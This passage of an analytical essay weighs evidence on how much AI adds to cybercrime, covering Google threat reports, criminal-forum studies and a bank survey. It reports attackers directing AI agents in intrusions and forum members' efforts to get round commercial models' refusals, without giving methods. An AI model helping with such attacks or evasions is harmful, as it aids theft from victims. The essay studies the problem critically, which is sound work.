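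By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI. It had found criminals preparing to attack many victims at once through a previously unknown flaw, and was highly confident that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw. This was the first such case Google had identified. Google warned the software's maker, which may have prevented the attack and any harm from it. The same report notes that attackers, like everyone else, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting.

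One example in the May report comes close to a claim of uplift. APT45, Google's name for a hacking group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive requests to AI to analyse known flaws and check ways of exploiting them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Google doesn't say whether the group then broke into more organisations.

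In September, Google described attackers who used agents to break into a cloud system and then steal passwords on a large scale in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that people still directed the agents and that Google had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Google's November report, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", opens with attackers' growing use of teams of autonomous agents.

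Google sells protection against these attacks, and on the day of the November report it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI security product. This commercial interest is a reason to treat the word "threshold" with some caution, but probably not to dismiss the trend. Google had the same interest in February, when it reported no breakthrough, and other companies and governments independently described agent-run attacks that autumn.

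John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, said in September that we can assume all attackers now use AI in some way. If he is right, we will soon be unable to measure how much harm AI adds by counting the crimes that involve it. Their share will approach 100%, as it would for crimes that involve a search engine, whether AI adds a great deal of harm or very little.

### What criminals tell each other

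Researchers who read criminals' own discussions have found much less change than the companies' reports suggest. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) picked out 97,895 discussions related to AI from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums. The discussions began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. The researchers analysed 3,203 closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

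Forum members were very interested in AI but had little success with it. Beginners got more from ready-made tools than from AI, because they couldn't tell when the AI's code was wrong. Experienced programmers found AI useful, mostly for routine problems they would previously have looked up online, and often in their legitimate jobs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw.

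The products sold as criminal chatbots were mostly disappointing. The apparent makers of one well-known example admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ordinary AI, and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT. Members also complained that by late 2024 it had become hard to get round the main commercial models' refusals, and that any methods they found usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues are strongly critical of the AI industry, so their conclusion that its safeguards work is more convincing than it would be from an AI company.

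AI did change some cheap, high-volume schemes. Members used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising money, write e-books and run social media accounts. Many made little money from this. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to chatbots instead.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the small effect to the fact that criminal tools were already easy to get, so AI's help with code saved little effort. Running the business, including dealing with customers and cashing out, took more work, and the researchers found almost no discussion of using agents for that. They advised governments and companies not to panic.

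Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a smaller study of 163 discussions on 21 forums from January to July 2025. The study also found criminals trying to repurpose mainstream AI services, and sellers advertising criminal versions.

Both studies predate the campaigns of autumn 2026. The Cambridge data ends even before the break-ins at Mexican government bodies, which began in late December 2025. Hughes and colleagues wrote that a major innovation might still emerge in 2026. The card thefts and the attacks on South Korean banks therefore don't refute their findings about 2025, but those findings can't be taken as a description of crime today.

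The forums also leave out organised gangs and state hackers, who talk in private. Anyone can join, so the forums attract beginners. A criminal with a profitable method has good reason not to describe it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were working well, somebody would be selling tools and guides for it, as happened with earlier innovations.

That reply is weaker for agents than for older criminal tools, because criminals can't charge much for something their customers can get for free. The operators in both large card thefts used free agent programs made for legitimate security testing. Forum members who asked for certain automated tools in 2025 were already being sent to the AI companies' own products.

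Some later evidence still supports the sceptics. In *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, published in June 2026, the security company Rapid7 concluded that criminals were using AI mainly to speed up routine tasks and, contrary to expectations, had not adopted fully autonomous systems. Rapid7 sells security, so it had little to gain from playing down the danger. Sophos, another security company, found sellers on criminal forums offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and users asking each other for help with basic setup.

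Researchers disagree about how much AI helps unskilled attackers. In their forum research, Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who were already skilled. In the Anthropic study, Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score (a correlation of 0.28), and argued that unskilled attackers could now run sophisticated operations. But the score partly reflects what a user tried to do, and a beginner can ask an agent for something dangerous as easily as an expert can. Settling the question would require knowing how often each group succeeded.

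### The bank survey

BioCatch's *The future of digital trust* (2026) surveyed 1,440 people who work on fraud, financial crime and risk at banks in 25 countries. Eighty percent of them said their institution had "encountered attacks utilizing agentic AI". In June 2026 several news sites used this figure to report that AI agents had attacked 80% of financial institutions.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Biometric Update's *Digital trust under threat from advanced fraud, AI agents* describes "an attack carried out by an AI agent", though an attack can use an agent without being carried out by one. Fintech News Singapore turned 80% of respondents into 80% of organisations. These could be very different numbers, because ten people at one large bank would count as ten respondents but only one organisation. To support the finding, it also cited an Interpol warning about criminals'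 growing use of agents. The warning may be sound, but it doesn't show how many banks have been attacked by agents.

BioCatch's summary doesn't give the wording of the question or define an attack. "Encountered" could cover anything from a large theft to a blocked login. It is also unclear how the respondents knew that an agent was involved. Some of the reported attacks may have been customers' own agents trying to check a balance. In the same survey, 72% said it would be very difficult to tell legitimate AI activity from malicious activity once agents commonly make payments.

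BioCatch commissioned the survey, according to *Banking security leaders see AI as the industry's top threat* (Bushell-Embling, 2026). The company sells banks software that detects fraud, including by spotting the use of AI agents, and had 357 financial institutions as customers by early 2026. A company in that position has little reason to ask a stricter question, though this doesn't make the survey false.

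The BioCatch survey is better evidence of how bankers feel than of how much AI has added to cybercrime. The share of respondents who said their bank's annual fraud losses were rising went from 59% in 2025 to 76% in 2026, but this doesn't show how much losses rose or whether AI was the reason.

### How investigators decide that AI was involved

The best evidence usually comes from AI companies' own records, which show what users asked for and what the model did. But each company sees only its own users, and none sees criminals who run open-weight models themselves. Google and Anthropic may therefore both be right, even though Google said in February that it had no evidence of criminals using the agents it had seen on sale, and Anthropic had described the Chinese espionage campaign three months earlier.

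Files that attackers leave exposed on their servers, as in the card thefts and the South Korean bank attacks, can show that the attackers used several models at once. But this evidence leaves out criminals who secure their files, and they may use AI quite differently.

Without either kind of record, investigators have to infer AI's role from the attack itself. Google attributed the attack it stopped in May to AI partly because the code had textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Such clues will become less useful as more programmers of all kinds use AI. Speed is even weaker evidence, because ordinary automated tools are also fast.

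AI companies have interests that could bias their reports of misuse in either direction. Reporting misuse makes them look vigilant and advertises how capable their models are. Hughes and colleagues argue that exaggerated claims about AI's dangers also attract investors and encourage regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. But a company may prefer to keep quiet about a crime its model made possible. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every figure is too high. They need access to the underlying data, which the companies generally don't publish.

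### What a sound estimate would need

Suppose, with invented figures, that some gangs start using agents while similar gangs don't.

| | Stolen the year before | Stolen the year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that start using agents | $10 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| Similar gangs that don't | $10 million | $13 million | $3 million |

A count of crimes involving AI, like the FBI's, could include all $16 million that the first group stole. The group stole $6 million more than it had before. But the other gangs also stole $3 million more, perhaps because cryptocurrency prices rose, so the best estimate of how much AI added is the remaining $3 million.

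Even the $3 million estimate could be wrong. The gangs that adopted agents may have been more ambitious and would have grown faster anyway. They may also have taken victims from the other gangs, in which case some of their gain would not be extra harm to the public. And if the other gangs were quietly using AI too, the true uplift would be larger than $3 million. This last problem is getting worse, because it is becoming hard to find criminals who don't use AI to compare against.

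Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying sudden changes. When an AI company bans a gang's accounts, the police and banks could check whether that gang's thefts fall in the following weeks, and by how much. They could also compare the same criminals before and after they adopted agents, which would be possible in the cases of CyberCartel and the South Korean hospital thefts.

Prices are another clue. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well AI safeguards work by tracking what criminals charge for images that models normally refuse to make. The same approach could apply to hacking, since the price of human specialists' work should fall if agents are replacing them.

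With any method, researchers would have to measure losses rather than attempts, subtract money that banks recovered, and choose cases at random rather than study only those in which somebody noticed AI. We would probably learn more from investigating a few hundred randomly chosen thefts, with banks, police and several AI companies sharing their records, than from another survey of thousands of bankers. The investigation would be slow and expensive, and each participant would have to reveal things it would rather keep private.
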